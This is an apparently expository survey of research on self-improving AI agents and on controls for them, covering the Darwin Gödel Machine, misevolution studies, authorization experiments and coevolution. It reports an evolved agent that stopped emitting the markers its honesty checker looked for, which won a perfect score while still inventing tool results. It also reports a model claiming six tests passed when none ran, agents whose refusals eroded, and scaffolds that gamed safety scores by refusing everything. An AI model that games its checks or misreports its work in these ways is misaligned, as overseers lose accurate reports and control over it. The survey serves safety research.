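The Darwin Gödel Machine runs each new version of itself on programming tasks and records how well it does, whereas the original Gödel machine needs a proof before it rewrites itself. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started it with one simple coding agent that could run shell commands and create or overwrite files. The agent's prompts, tools and procedure for solving a task evolved, while its language model stayed the same. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, call this harness around the model a scaffold, and note that changes to it are usually faster and easier to reverse than changes to a model's weights.

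### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Each iteration produces one new agent:

1. Choose a parent from the archive, favoring agents that score well and have few working children.
2. Give the record of one of the parent's failed tasks to a separate model, OpenAI's o1, which proposes a general improvement.
3. Have the parent make that change to its own code, using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
4. Test the new agent on 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, test it on 50 more. On the main benchmark, the strongest agents then face another 140.
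5. Add the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent.

If a parent solves a share a of its tasks and has n working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5, about ten times the 0.047 of a childless agent that solves 20%. After nine working children, the stronger agent's weight falls to 0.05, and the two are almost equally likely to be the next parent. Every imperfect agent keeps some chance of being chosen, so the search can return to an old version that once looked unpromising.

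The agents could not edit the archive, the benchmark, the rule for choosing parents, the step in which o1 proposes a change, or the weights of any model.

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench contains real problems reported in open-source Python projects, and Polyglot contains smaller exercises in several programming languages. On SWE-bench, the starting agent solved 20.0% of the tasks and the best evolved agent solved 50.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the figures were 14.2% and 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents learned to replace a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one.

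The best Polyglot agent had scored 38.0% on the smaller set of tasks used during the search. Its score probably dropped on the full benchmark partly because picking the best of many scores on reused tasks favors agents that got lucky. The SWE-bench score also comes from tasks used in the search, so it may be somewhat high for the same reason, though luck could not explain a rise of 30 points.

Answers could also have leaked, because o1 received the hidden tests for each failed task. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and code changes and found no sign of memorized solutions. The evolved SWE-bench scaffold also helped a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 59.5% of tasks with it and 19.0% with the original. The evolved Polyglot scaffold transferred less well, raising the scores of two other models by little more than one percentage point each.

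Zhang and colleagues ran two ablations (versions with one part removed) to find out which parts of the system mattered. In one, the initial agent made every edit, so the editor never improved. In the other, the system had no archive and always edited its latest working version. They also tried a greedy version that always chose the highest-scoring parent. The Polyglot scores here are for the smaller set of tasks.

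| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Initial agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The archive made the largest difference. Without it, one bad edit became the starting point for all later edits. In the full SWE-bench run, two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their parents.

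One SWE-bench run of the full system took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, compared with $10,000 for either ablation, so the versions are matched on number of edits but not on budget. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their low scores are little evidence of what current agents can do, although the comparison between versions may still hold.

### Whether an edit fixes the failure behind it

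A rising score suggests that the agents learned from their mistakes. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, October 2026) tests this using the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine and its two ablations. The system prompted each edit with a task picked at random from those the parent had failed, so the results can be compared with chance. For example, if a new version solves 3 of the 30 tasks that its parent failed, and the edit had nothing to do with the task that prompted it, there is a 10% chance that this task is among the three.

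Adding up these chances over 145 edits gives 16.4 expected repairs of the failures that prompted them. The edits repaired 12 of these failures (8.3%), compared with 11.6% of the parents' other failures, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If edits had truly been eight percentage points more likely to repair the failures that prompted them than other failures, a test of this size would have detected the difference about 89% of the time.

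The feedback could still be useful, because the instructions asked o1 for general improvements, and an edit that helps equally with every failure would show no special effect on the one that prompted it. But the individual edits did not help much. Of the roughly 58 tasks that parent and child had both tried, a typical edit in the full SWE-bench run fixed about 7 and broke about 6.

Selection can turn such edits into a rising score. He simulated the three SWE-bench runs, assuming that edits vary in quality but have an average effect of zero. The median best scores were close to those observed: 51% for the full system (observed 50%), 44% when the initial agent made every edit (observed 39%) and 24% without an archive (observed 23%). Because the simulations used statistics from the same runs, they show that undirected variation could have produced these results, but not that it did.

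The simulations also make the first ablation less convincing. In 90% of them, the best score fell between 37% and 65% for the full system and between 31% and 59% with a fixed editor. Under that model, an 11-point gap between two single runs could be due to chance. The evidence from Polyglot is firmer because Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on that benchmark, and its scores varied little around an average of 40.7%.

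Self-editing had one clear benefit, which was that more of the new agents worked. On SWE-bench, 49% of attempts produced a working agent when the parent edited itself, compared with 33% when the initial agent did the editing. On Polyglot, the figures were 75% and 23%. As the agents improved, the initial agent became less reliable at editing them.

Controlled experiments by He show that feedback can direct an edit under other conditions. In the first, a small language model, Qwen3-4B, answered 180 reasoning questions by following three lines of instructions. The same model was then given one of its failures, with the correct answer, and rewrote the instructions. Of 27 usable revisions, 14 fixed the question shown, nearly twice the 7.6 expected by chance. Yet the revisions lowered the overall score by 19 percentage points on average. Many had changed the line that set the length and format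 of answers, and more than half of the answers that went from right to wrong were cut off or lacked the required format.

A second experiment prevented the editor from changing that line, and the average loss shrank to one point or less. In the same experiment, Qwen3-4B fixed a target question 20 points more often after seeing the failure on that question than after seeing a similar failure from the same category. For Phi-4-mini, another small model, the difference was 7 points and not statistically significant. Scores on new questions rose mainly when many failures had one repairable cause, such as a planted instruction to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten.

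These experiments used small models, and the log analysis covers a single system built on o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so stronger models may make better-targeted edits. Even so, a developer who shows an agent a safety failure and asks it to improve should not assume the edit will prevent that failure. The developer needs to retest the failure, related cases, and cases the agent used to handle correctly.

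### Reward hacking and safeguards

Zhang and colleagues also applied the Darwin Gödel Machine to an honesty problem. When given very long input, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as ordinary text without running the tool. In one case it reported that six software tests had passed when it had run none.

Each agent got a score from 0 to 2, averaged over three SWE-bench tasks. It earned one point for not making up tool use and a second for using real tools throughout. To help detect made-up tool use, the agent's code wrote special markers into the log whenever a tool actually ran. A model that imitated tool use tended to copy these markers into its own text, and a checking function looked for them there.

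In 150 iterations, one agent reached a score of 1.67 by methods such as deleting invented tool results from its output. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its line of descent. It had stopped writing the markers that the checking function searched for, despite an instruction not to change them. This agent could still invent tool results, but a developer who deployed the highest scorer would have chosen it.

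This happened even though Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking function from the agents. They report that such hacking was more frequent when agents could see the function, but they give no rates, so how much hiding it helped is unknown. Hiding the function could not protect the log it relied on, because the agent could edit the code that wrote the log. Moving that code outside the agent would have closed this loophole.

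The researchers found the hack by reading the code change preserved in the archive. The archive recorded every agent's ancestry, which was one of the safeguards and also allowed rollback. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated environments with time limits and restricted network access, and could not alter the host computer. They could change only their own Python code, and nobody used the evolved agents in real software projects.

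Zhang and colleagues found no harmful or malicious behavior in the main experiments, but they did not test whether the sandbox could contain an agent that tried to escape. The benchmark scores did not measure safety, so agents were not selected for it. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding safety to the score, or keeping one part of the system unmodifiable so that it can evaluate and halt the rest.

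### Hyperagents and other descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving itself. This is plausible when the task is coding, but an agent doesn't learn to edit its own software by learning to write better poetry. Zhang and colleagues therefore made the editing agent itself editable in *Hyperagents*. The initial editing agent received only earlier results, the number of iterations left, and a general instruction to modify any part of the program.

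The experiments covered two kinds of task, predicting whether a conference would accept a paper and writing reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The scores are medians over five runs on tasks kept out of the search.

| Method | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The same, adapted to each task by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
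| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed editing agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

The rise from 0 to 0.710 overstates the gain in judgment, because the starting agent scored zero for answering in the wrong format. Coin flips in the right format would score about 0.5. Hyperagents clearly beat the original system, but its lead over the hand-adapted version was not statistically significant. On Polyglot, Hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. Its main advantage is that people did not need to redesign the improvement step for each new task.

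A transfer experiment tested whether the editing agent itself had improved. The researchers used agents evolved on the paper and robot tasks to develop graders for Olympiad mathematics. After 50 iterations, the best grader had gained 0.630. Transferring only the editing agent gave a gain of 0.620, while transferring only the agent that does the task gave 0.100. The evolved editors had added a record of past scores and a memory of what had worked, both of which are useful in any domain.

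This is evidence of a better improvement process, but not of accelerating progress. When the editor could keep changing for 200 iterations, runs started with transferred agents reached 0.640 and those started from scratch reached 0.610, which was not a statistically significant difference.

Hyperagents ran under similar safeguards, with code in restricted containers and public logs of every prompt, tool call and code change. The agents could not see the final test tasks. The paper acknowledges that this keeps them from learning the test answers but not from gaming the training score. It also warns that such systems could eventually change faster than people can audit them, and that sandboxes and controlled evaluations may become inadequate as capabilities grow.

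Other successors change narrower parts of the design. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine as choosing parents by the combined results of an agent and all its descendants, so an agent with a modest score can be favored as a parent if its descendants have done well. The Mendel Gödel Machine keeps this rule but gives the editor more evidence. An edit can draw on the agent's attempts at two different tasks, or on attempts at the same task by the agent and an agent from another line.

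Evolving the scaffold can also produce large gains with models much newer than those of 2024. The Mendel Gödel Machine raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3% with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

### Loss of safety during self-improvement

The agents described so far changed to score higher on tasks, and few of the experiments measured what happened to their safety. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured this for four kinds of change. The paper calls self-improvement with unintended harmful results "misevolution", but most of its experiments did not involve evolutionary search.

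The models changed through self-training, in which a model updates its weights using tasks it generates itself. Every model tested became less safe after training on self-generated data, even though the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Safety declined gradually over 200 training steps. After self-training, a separate agent that operates a computer stopped refusing some harmful requests and no longer avoided phishing sites.

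A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through SWE-bench for three rounds and wrote down strategies for later use, which changed its memory but not its weights. With these notes in its input, its refusals of requests for harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent did not refuse but the attack still failed. Removing the notes would restore the original agent, whereas undoing self-training requires a saved copy of the old weights.

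An agent can also learn the wrong goal from its memory. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had begun to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings, and its safety collapsed. Shao and colleagues also gave seven models invented work histories in 40 cases from sales, service, medicine and finance. Models including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated what had earned good ratings, against the interests of users or others affected, in more than 60% of cases. Without the histories, no model did so. Because the researchers wrote the histories to contain this temptation, the rate does not show how often real experience would have the same effect.

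In the tool experiment, agents received 25 pairs of tasks. The first task was harmless and gave the agent a reason to build a tool, such as one for unpacking files. The second was similar but had a security risk, such as an archive that could overwrite system files. Across eight models, agents acted unsafely in the second task 65.5% of the time on average, either because the tool was insecure or because they used it without the necessary checks. There is no baseline for this figure, so we can't tell how much of the danger comes from reuse and how much from the models' general carelessness about security. Agents were also poor at spotting malicious code hidden in public software, and the best model refused to adopt it only 7.3% of the time.

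The workflow experiment came closest to evolutionary search. It used AFlow, a method that altered the sequence of steps an agent follows, scored each version on programming problems and built on the promising ones. AFlow used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a branching tree of candidates, instead of breeding a population. After 20 iterations, the agent's refusal rate for harmful requests had fallen from 36.3% to 5.6%.

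The chosen workflow made three attempts and picked the best. Though it looked harmless, this can reduce refusals, because an answer that complies in detail can look better than a refusal. If the attempts were independent and the workflow refused only when all three attempts were refusals, the refusal rate would be 0.363³, or 4.8%, close to the measured 5.6%. Selection among answers could explain nearly all of the fall in refusals without any change in the model. An evolutionary search that rewards only task performance could find the same workflow. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents also learned to make several attempts and pick one, although nobody measured whether this reduced their refusals.

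Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy for each kind of change. They gave the self-trained model extra safety training, told the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, and added an instruction to consider safety to the workflow's selection step.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After the change | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Safe answers | above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
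| Memory | Refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | Refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

None of the three remedies restored the original level of safety. A warning about unsafe code worked better for public software, raising the best model's refusals of malicious projects from 7.3% to 69.0%, but the agent still accepted nearly a third. For tools that agents write, Shao and colleagues propose scanning each new tool for known weaknesses and having a second model check it before reuse, but they did not test this.

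The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones. The more capable models tested were not reliably safer. In the cases with invented work histories, GPT-5 was the least likely to act unsafely and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most likely, although both were among the strongest models tested.

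## Experiments on controls for self-modifying agents

Shao and colleagues tried remedies that gave the agent more training or new instructions. A developer can instead control the loop around the agent, including which new versions may run and which version the next edit starts from. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, from October 2026, tests such controls separately on small programs that need permission before they act.

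### The authorization tasks

Each program handles a stream of requests and may carry out a request only if it has permission at that moment. There are four kinds of task: reading data for logged-in users, writing files inside an allowed folder, using tools under a limited approval, and acting on a simulated user's consent. Permissions change between requests, for example when a user withdraws consent or a link in the file system starts to point outside the allowed folder.

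Every history starts from a correct program, called the founder. In each generation of the main experiments, a language model receives one version and writes two new ones. Its usual instruction is to reduce the program's resource use without breaking any permission rule. A full permission check uses 10 to 12 units and the action itself uses 1, so most of the possible reduction comes from checking less often. The language model never changes, which makes this loop simpler than one in which the model also evolves.

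The environment records every action independently of what the program reports. A program is unsafe if it acts without permission. To be fully correct, it must also complete all permitted work, so refusing every request does not count as a repair.

### A permission saved for too long

Suppose a permission check takes 12 units of work, an action takes 1, and looking up the version number of an access token takes 1. The founder program checks permission for every request, so ten requests take 10 × (12 + 1) = 130 units. A more efficient program checks permission once, saves the answer, and for each later request only looks up the version number to see whether it has changed. Its first request takes 14 units and the other nine take 2 each, for a total of 32. This is safe as long as every change in permission changes the version number.

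Then the service adds delegation, which lets a manager pass a permission to an assistant. Revoking the manager's permission also revokes the assistant's, but the version number of the assistant's token stays the same. The more efficient program passed every test that existed before the change, but it keeps acting on its saved answer. The founder remains correct because it checks every time.

The loop now needs rules for deciding which versions pass the tests, which version runs, and which version the language model edits next. The experiments change one of these rules at a time.

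### Old scores in the archive

In one experiment, three language models edited programs in 72 histories. After four generations, the researchers added a new rule, either delegation or a similar one, and tests for it. The new rule made 22 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 24 programs unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to miss permitted work instead, and Qwen3 Coder's stayed correct.

The search then continued with an archive. The researchers varied whether a version had to pass the current tests or could rely on its old score before the loop edited or ran it. They also wrote independent tests that combined events in new ways, and kept these tests out of the search.

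| To be edited | To run | Unsafe on main tests | Unsafe on independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old score | Old score | 22 of 72 | 23 of 72 |
| Current tests | Old score | 22 of 72 | 23 of 72 |
| Old score | Current tests | 0 of 72 | 2 of 72 |
| Current tests | Current tests | 0 of 72 | 0 of 72 |

Rechecking only the version chosen for editing did not reduce the number of unsafe programs that ran. Rechecking the version chosen to run made every final program correct on the main tests and required 23% more test runs. A loop without an archive, which compared its latest version with two new edits under the current tests, also recovered immediately. The archive was the most valuable part of the Darwin Gödel Machine, but an archive with outdated scores can be worse than no archive.

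A second experiment used the archive and selection code of two existing systems, OpenEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine. In 22 of 48 histories, old scores kept an unsafe program in use until the search ended after 100 edits, although every affected archive contained a correct program. In one history, a program with a saved permission had an old score of 0.108 and a current score of zero. It remained ranked first, while correct programs from the 9th and 13th edits went unused.

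Score refresh reruns the stored programs on the current tests and updates their scores before the search continues. In that history, it selected the program from the 13th edit without waiting for new code. Across all 48 histories, with refreshed scores, no program was unsafe on the main tests after 60 edits, and 3 were unsafe on the independent tests. With old scores, 22 were unsafe on the main tests and 25 on the independent tests.

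All 22 unsafe histories on the main tests had GPT-5.6 Sol as the editor. On a separate task built around Casbin, a real permission engine, old scores preserved unsafe programs in 12 of 24 histories, with Sonnet as the editor. The language model alone therefore does not determine where this problem will appear.

Score refresh depends on someone noticing the new rule and writing tests for it. In these experiments, the tests arrived at the same time as the rule. A real system would be unprotected until its developers wrote the tests.

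### When every version fails

If the current version and both proposed replacements fail the tests, a loop that keeps the current version continues to run a program known to be faulty.

To isolate the rule for what to run when no repair is acceptable, the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet the same 42 unsafe programs and asked each for two repairs per program. GPT-5.6 Sol produced no acceptable repair in 6 cases, and Sonnet produced none in 8. Keeping the current version left all 14 cases unsafe, while returning to the founder made all 14 safe. This is unsurprising because the founder was still correct, but it shows that a better detector would not have helped without a different rule for what to run.

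An older version also needs a fresh check before rollback. In the 72 histories with a new rule, the latest version that had passed all the old tests was checked under the new rule, and it was unsafe in 20 histories and failed in other ways in 15. Validated rollback therefore runs a past version only if it passes the current tests, and pauses the system if none does.

In another experiment, a rule change invalidated every earlier version, including the founder, in 24 histories. The language model produced a working repair within one generation in 23 of them and within two in the other. Pausing prevented unsafe actions in the meantime but also stopped all work. This could be unacceptable for a system that cannot safely stop, such as one controlling a moving vehicle.

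### Which version to edit next

Another experiment used the same 42 unsafe programs to test whether a repair should start from the current code or from the founder. The programs came from three models, Devstral 2, GLM 4.7 Flash and Qwen3 Coder, and each model had six generations to repair its own failures. After six generations, 14 programs were still unsafe when the models edited the current code, compared with 1 when they edited the founder. The test feedback was the same in both cases, and the loop kept the current version whenever every candidate failed.

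Most of the difference came from Qwen. The starting point mattered less for stronger editors. GPT-5.6 Sol repaired all 42 programs from either starting point, while Sonnet left 1 unsafe when it edited the current code and none when it edited the founder. Both still sometimes ran incorrect versions along the way, but returning to the founder during repairs prevented this.

One recorded repair shows why a search for efficiency may reject a correct fix. A user withdrew consent after two of four requests. The faulty program asked for consent once and acted four times, which used 12 + 4 = 16 units. The repaired program asked every time and acted only twice, which used 48 + 2 = 50 units, about three times as many.

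Editing the founder assumes that a correct founder exists and is still useful. It also discards later improvements, which is a small loss for a short permission program but a larger one for an agent that has acquired tools and features over months.

### Savings and the cost of testing

The largest experiment followed 288 matched sets of histories for 12 generations without changing the permission rules. The first three conditions in this table used only half the tests until the fourth generation. Savings are the average reduction in the program's running cost compared with the founder's.

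| Control | Unsafe at the end | Fully correct at the end | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the current version | 65 | 193 | 60.9% |
| Edit the founder | 10 | 269 | 47.9% |
| Block unauthorized actions as they occur | 0 | 253 | 47.9% |
| Validated rollback | 0 | 288 | 43.5% |
| All tests from the start | 0 | 288 | 43.4% |

The larger savings in the first row include money that programs saved by skipping necessary checks. Blocking actions as they occur removed the unauthorized ones, but 35 programs still failed to do all their permitted work.

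These savings exclude the cost of testing, which exceeds them if each version handles only one batch of routine work. At 100 batches per version, the total cost including tests was 63% of the founder's with full testing and 65% with rollback. The published figures imply that full testing breaks even at about six batches per version and rollback at about eight. The totals exclude the cost of using the language model to write the edits.

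The tasks make saving permissions unusually tempting, so the failure rates may not carry over to other agents. The researchers also evolved customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. These agents sometimes proposed an action after the customer had withdrawn permission, but the experiment did not show that evolution made this more common.

### Held-out selection of an agent's notes

Many agents improve by rewriting the notes in their prompt, without changing their code. *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong, June 2026) tests a way to decide which notes to keep. In its method, RSEA, the notes consist of a general strategy, a list of skills and a set of procedures. RSEA tries the notes on one group of tasks, has the language model rewrite them, and scores the new notes on a held-out group. It saves them as its best only if they score higher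 than every earlier set and higher than using no notes. If no set beats using no notes, the agent runs without them.

The comparison included ReAct (the unmodified base agent) and five other methods for adapting it. GEPA evolves a prompt, Agent Workflow Memory collects procedures from successful attempts, and ACE builds up a list of advice. Dynamic Cheatsheet revises its notes during use without checking them on held-out data. Reflexion lets the agent reflect on a failed task and try again, so its results should be compared with those of other methods that allow retries. The table covers the methods without retries.

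| Method | Shopping score (WebShop) | Customer service (τ-bench) | Household tasks (ALFWorld) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.429 | 41.7% | 64.6% |
| RSEA | 0.437 | 40.0% | 69.3% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 0.136 | 36.7% | 70.7% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 0.460 | 51.7% | 65.4% |
| GEPA | 0.415 | 41.7% | 63.9% |
| ACE | 0.453 | 40.0% | 66.9% |

RSEA was never significantly worse than ReAct. On a fourth benchmark, GAIA, RSEA scored 13.3% and ReAct 16.7%, a difference of one task out of 30. The customer-service gap was also one task, out of 60. With samples this small, a real loss of several percentage points might not be statistically significant.

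Nguyen and colleagues attribute RSEA's reliability mainly to the gate. The shopping result partly supports this, because every rewritten set of notes did worse on the held-out tasks and the gate rejected them all. But Dynamic Cheatsheet differs from RSEA in other ways besides lacking a gate, and Agent Workflow Memory, which also lacks one, scored above ReAct on all three benchmarks in the table. RSEA itself scored 66.7% on new household tasks without the gate and 67.3% with it. The notes had scored 100% on the tasks used to select them, so the gate's clearest benefit there was a more realistic estimate of performance.

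The gate requires extra runs in every generation and relies on future tasks resembling the held-out ones. It also reuses those tasks, so over many rounds it can favor notes that scored well by chance. Error budgets with fresh data address this problem. Because the gate measures only task success, it would not catch notes like those that made Shao and colleagues' coding agent refuse less often.

### Mutations that preserve behavior

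Another approach limits how far a new version can differ from its parent. *Safe Mutations for Deep and Recurrent Neural Networks through Output Gradients* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) applied this to evolved neural networks. A random change to thousands of weights usually breaks a network, because some weights affect its output far more than others. The method estimates how sensitive the outputs are to each weight and divides that weight's mutation by the estimate.

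For a network with one output y and I recorded inputs, the sensitivity of weight w is

s = (1/I) Σ |∂y(xᵢ)/∂w|.

With several outputs, the method squares their sensitivities, adds them and takes the square root. Suppose one weight has a sensitivity of 10 and another 0.1, and the random mutation is 0.05 for both. Without the adjustment, the output changes by about 0.5 for the first and 0.005 for the second. The adjusted mutations are 0.005 and 0.5, and each changes the output by about 0.05.

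On a maze task with a 16-layer network, only this version of the method succeeded in all 20 runs. It requires a lot of computation because it calculates a separate gradient for every recorded input. A version that needs less computation adds the gradients before measuring their size. In the same maze, it evolved significantly more successful networks than ordinary mutation when the networks had 32 to 101 layers. However, opposite effects cancel when the gradients are added, so a weight that makes a robot turn left in one situation and right in another can appear to have no effect.

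"Safe" here means the child behaves much like its parent on the recorded inputs. If the parent is dangerous, the child probably is too. A weight that matters only in rare situations, such as emergencies, may also have almost no sensitivity if the record contains none of them, and the formula then allows it an especially large change.

The gradient calculation does not apply to an edit to program code, but a developer can still compare the old and new programs on recorded inputs. The program that saved its permission would have passed this comparison until the service introduced delegation.

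### Safety as a second objective

Selection can also reward safety directly. *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) evolved scaffolds in which several copies of a language model work together. Starting from seven hand-written designs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ten new ones in each of 20 generations. The search grouped scaffolds with similar code and chose parents from each group's Pareto front for capability and safety. A language model scored safety by judging the scaffolds' answers to harmful requests disguised by various attack methods.

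Rosser and Foerster report an average safety gain of 79.4% across three searches, each with a different capability benchmark. This is a relative gain over the safest starting design, which answered 40.8% of the harmful requests safely. For each capability benchmark, the table compares the best starting score with the score of the scaffold they selected for its overall balance.

| Benchmark | Best starting capability | Selected capability | Selected safety | Selected helpfulness |
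|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 78.0 | 62.0 | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 81.6 | 84.0 | 84.4% | 76.0% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 32.4 | 36.8 | 49.2% | 86.8% |

Safety scores roughly doubled in two searches and rose by about a fifth in the third. On DROP, the safest scaffold scored well below the best starting design, although the paper describes capability as maintained or improved. Another scaffold from that search scored 79.0 on DROP but only 46.4% on safety. A Pareto front keeps both scaffolds, so someone must still decide how much safety is enough.

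One scaffold in the GPQA search gave safe answers to 95.2% of harmful requests, largely because it refused questions outside its field. It scored 49.6% on helpfulness, compared with 85% to 87% for the starting designs. Rosser and Foerster detected this reward hacking with the separate helpfulness test and excluded such scaffolds when choosing the best.

They also ran the search with the safety score reversed, to see whether it would produce dangerous scaffolds. The worst scaffold gave harmful answers 81.6% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the worst starting design. The confidence intervals overlap, so this is weak evidence for their suggestion that scaffolding is more likely to weaken a model's safety than to strengthen it.

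*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) proposes adding safety tests to those an agent must pass before it can edit the next version. A minimum required safety score would stop a search from gaining capability by letting safety fall below that score. A scaffold could still pass by refusing every request, unless the tests also include harmless requests that it must answer.

### People as the fitness function

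If no formula captures what people want, they can use interactive evolution, in which a program shows several candidates and a person selects those that will have offspring. Lehman suggested in 2019 that this might reduce negative side effects, since a person would object to a broken vase even if a fitness function doesn't penalize it.

The main constraint on human review is people's attention. *Deep Interactive Evolution* (2018) notes that people tire after relatively few generations. Evaluating 80 new agents on 60 tasks each, roughly the scale of a Darwin Gödel Machine run, produces 4,800 results. At one minute per result, a person would need 80 hours to review them all, and a minute may not be enough to notice a missing permission check.

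Researchers have tried several ways to reduce the work of judging candidates. *Paired Comparisons-based Interactive Differential Evolution* (2009) shows people two candidates at a time instead of the whole population. Other systems let many people share the task, so that one person can continue from a candidate that someone else found promising. Sharing can mix conflicting standards, which matters more when people judge safety than when they choose pictures.

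A surrogate model can learn from a person's choices and then select on that person's behalf for several generations. According to *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (2023), the person gives up immediate control, and the model may fit the latest choices too closely or too loosely. Evolution can also exploit the surrogate's errors, so the person needs to keep checking new candidates.

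Most of this work on human selection concerns art and design, where people can often judge a result at a glance. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* points out that complex products are hard for people to judge. None of these studies tested whether human selection makes a self-modifying agent safer.

### Permissions that survive a change of version

Even a good selection rule can accept a bad version, so developers also need to limit what any version can do. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) keeps all its safeguards in parts of the system that the agent cannot edit, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine ran its agents in a sandbox.

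Permissions are harder to manage when an agent has several live versions. Suppose an agent is allowed to spend $100 and creates two successors while it continues to run. If each successor receives a copy of the permission, the three agents can spend $300 in total without any of them exceeding its own limit. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) argues that a controller must therefore track the permissions of all live versions together.

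An agent can also change after it receives permission. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests tying an agent's credentials to a digital fingerprint of its model, instructions, tools and memory. Any change to these would cancel the credentials, and the agent would have to obtain new ones. An agent that updates its memory every few minutes would need new credentials just as often, so developers would have to decide which changes should require reauthorization.

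Rollback also has a limit, because restoring old code does not recall a sent email or reverse a payment. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) therefore recommends separate authorization and physical or spending limits for actions with serious consequences.

### When the validator is wrong

The researchers assumed that the validator in the authorization experiments was correct for the cases it tests, and they did not vary how it worked. The independent tests still give some idea of what happens when a validator misses some cases. One of the three programs that remained unsafe after score refresh saved a separate decision for each request but only one version number for all of them. After permissions changed, a new check on one request updated the shared number, so the program treated its old decision on another request as current. The program passed the main tests because they did not include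 that sequence.

Refreshing the scores again would not have removed this program, and validated rollback could have returned to it, because both controls reuse the validator and repeat its mistakes. Editing the founder avoids inheriting the fault, but a new edit with the same fault would pass the validator.

Selection for low cost makes such gaps more dangerous. In the consent task, when the loop edited its current version, 60 of the 61 changes from a safe program to an unsafe one also lowered the program's cost. If the validator misses a skipped check, the search will tend to select the program that skips it. A validator can also reject correct programs, which leads to unnecessary pauses or the loss of useful improvements.

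Replacing a faulty validator is risky because a higher pass rate may only mean that the new tests are easier. Pu and colleagues suggest freezing a set of candidates and scoring them with the old validator, the new one and a protected reference. Suppose the new validator accepts ten versions that the old one rejected. If nine of them pass as safe on the reference, the old validator was probably too strict, but if nine are unsafe, the update has weakened the validator. The reference must stay out of the search, as the independent tests did in the authorization experiments, or the agent may evolve to exploit the reference's gaps too.

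## Experiments in which tests and tested systems evolve together

A fixed test suite becomes less useful as a system adapts to it, because a test that every version passes no longer helps to choose between them. Competitive coevolution tries to renew the suite by evolving a population of tests alongside the population of systems. The search favors systems that pass the current tests, and it favors tests that the current systems fail.

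### Sorting networks and evolving test lists

In *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) used coevolution to design sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparisons, each of which looks at two positions in a list and swaps their contents if they are out of order. For three items, comparing positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again sorts every list. Without the last comparison, the network still sorts seven of the eight possible lists of zeros and ones. Only 1, 1, 0 exposes the fault, because the network turns it into 1, 0, 1. If the search rewards lists for exposing failures, copies of 1, 1, 0 will spread.

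Hillis looked for short networks that sort 16 items. The best one known at the time had 60 comparisons. With random test lists, nearly all viable networks soon passed most of the tests, and the best network found had 65 comparisons. Hillis then evolved groups of 10 to 20 test lists alongside the networks, scoring each group by how many of its lists a neighboring network failed to sort. The best network from this search had 61 comparisons.

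Whenever a flawed network became common, lists that exposed its flaw became common too, which kept the population from settling on that network. Coevolution also needed fewer tests per network, so the search could run for tens of thousands of generations instead of about 5,000. Hillis reports only the best network from each method, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better tests and how much from longer runs.

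The test lists evolved, but the definition of failure, a list the network left out of order, stayed the same. Hillis could also check any finished network completely, because a network that sorts all 65,536 lists of 16 zeros and ones will sort any list of 16 items. Driving systems and language models have no such complete check.

### Disengagement, cycling and forgetting

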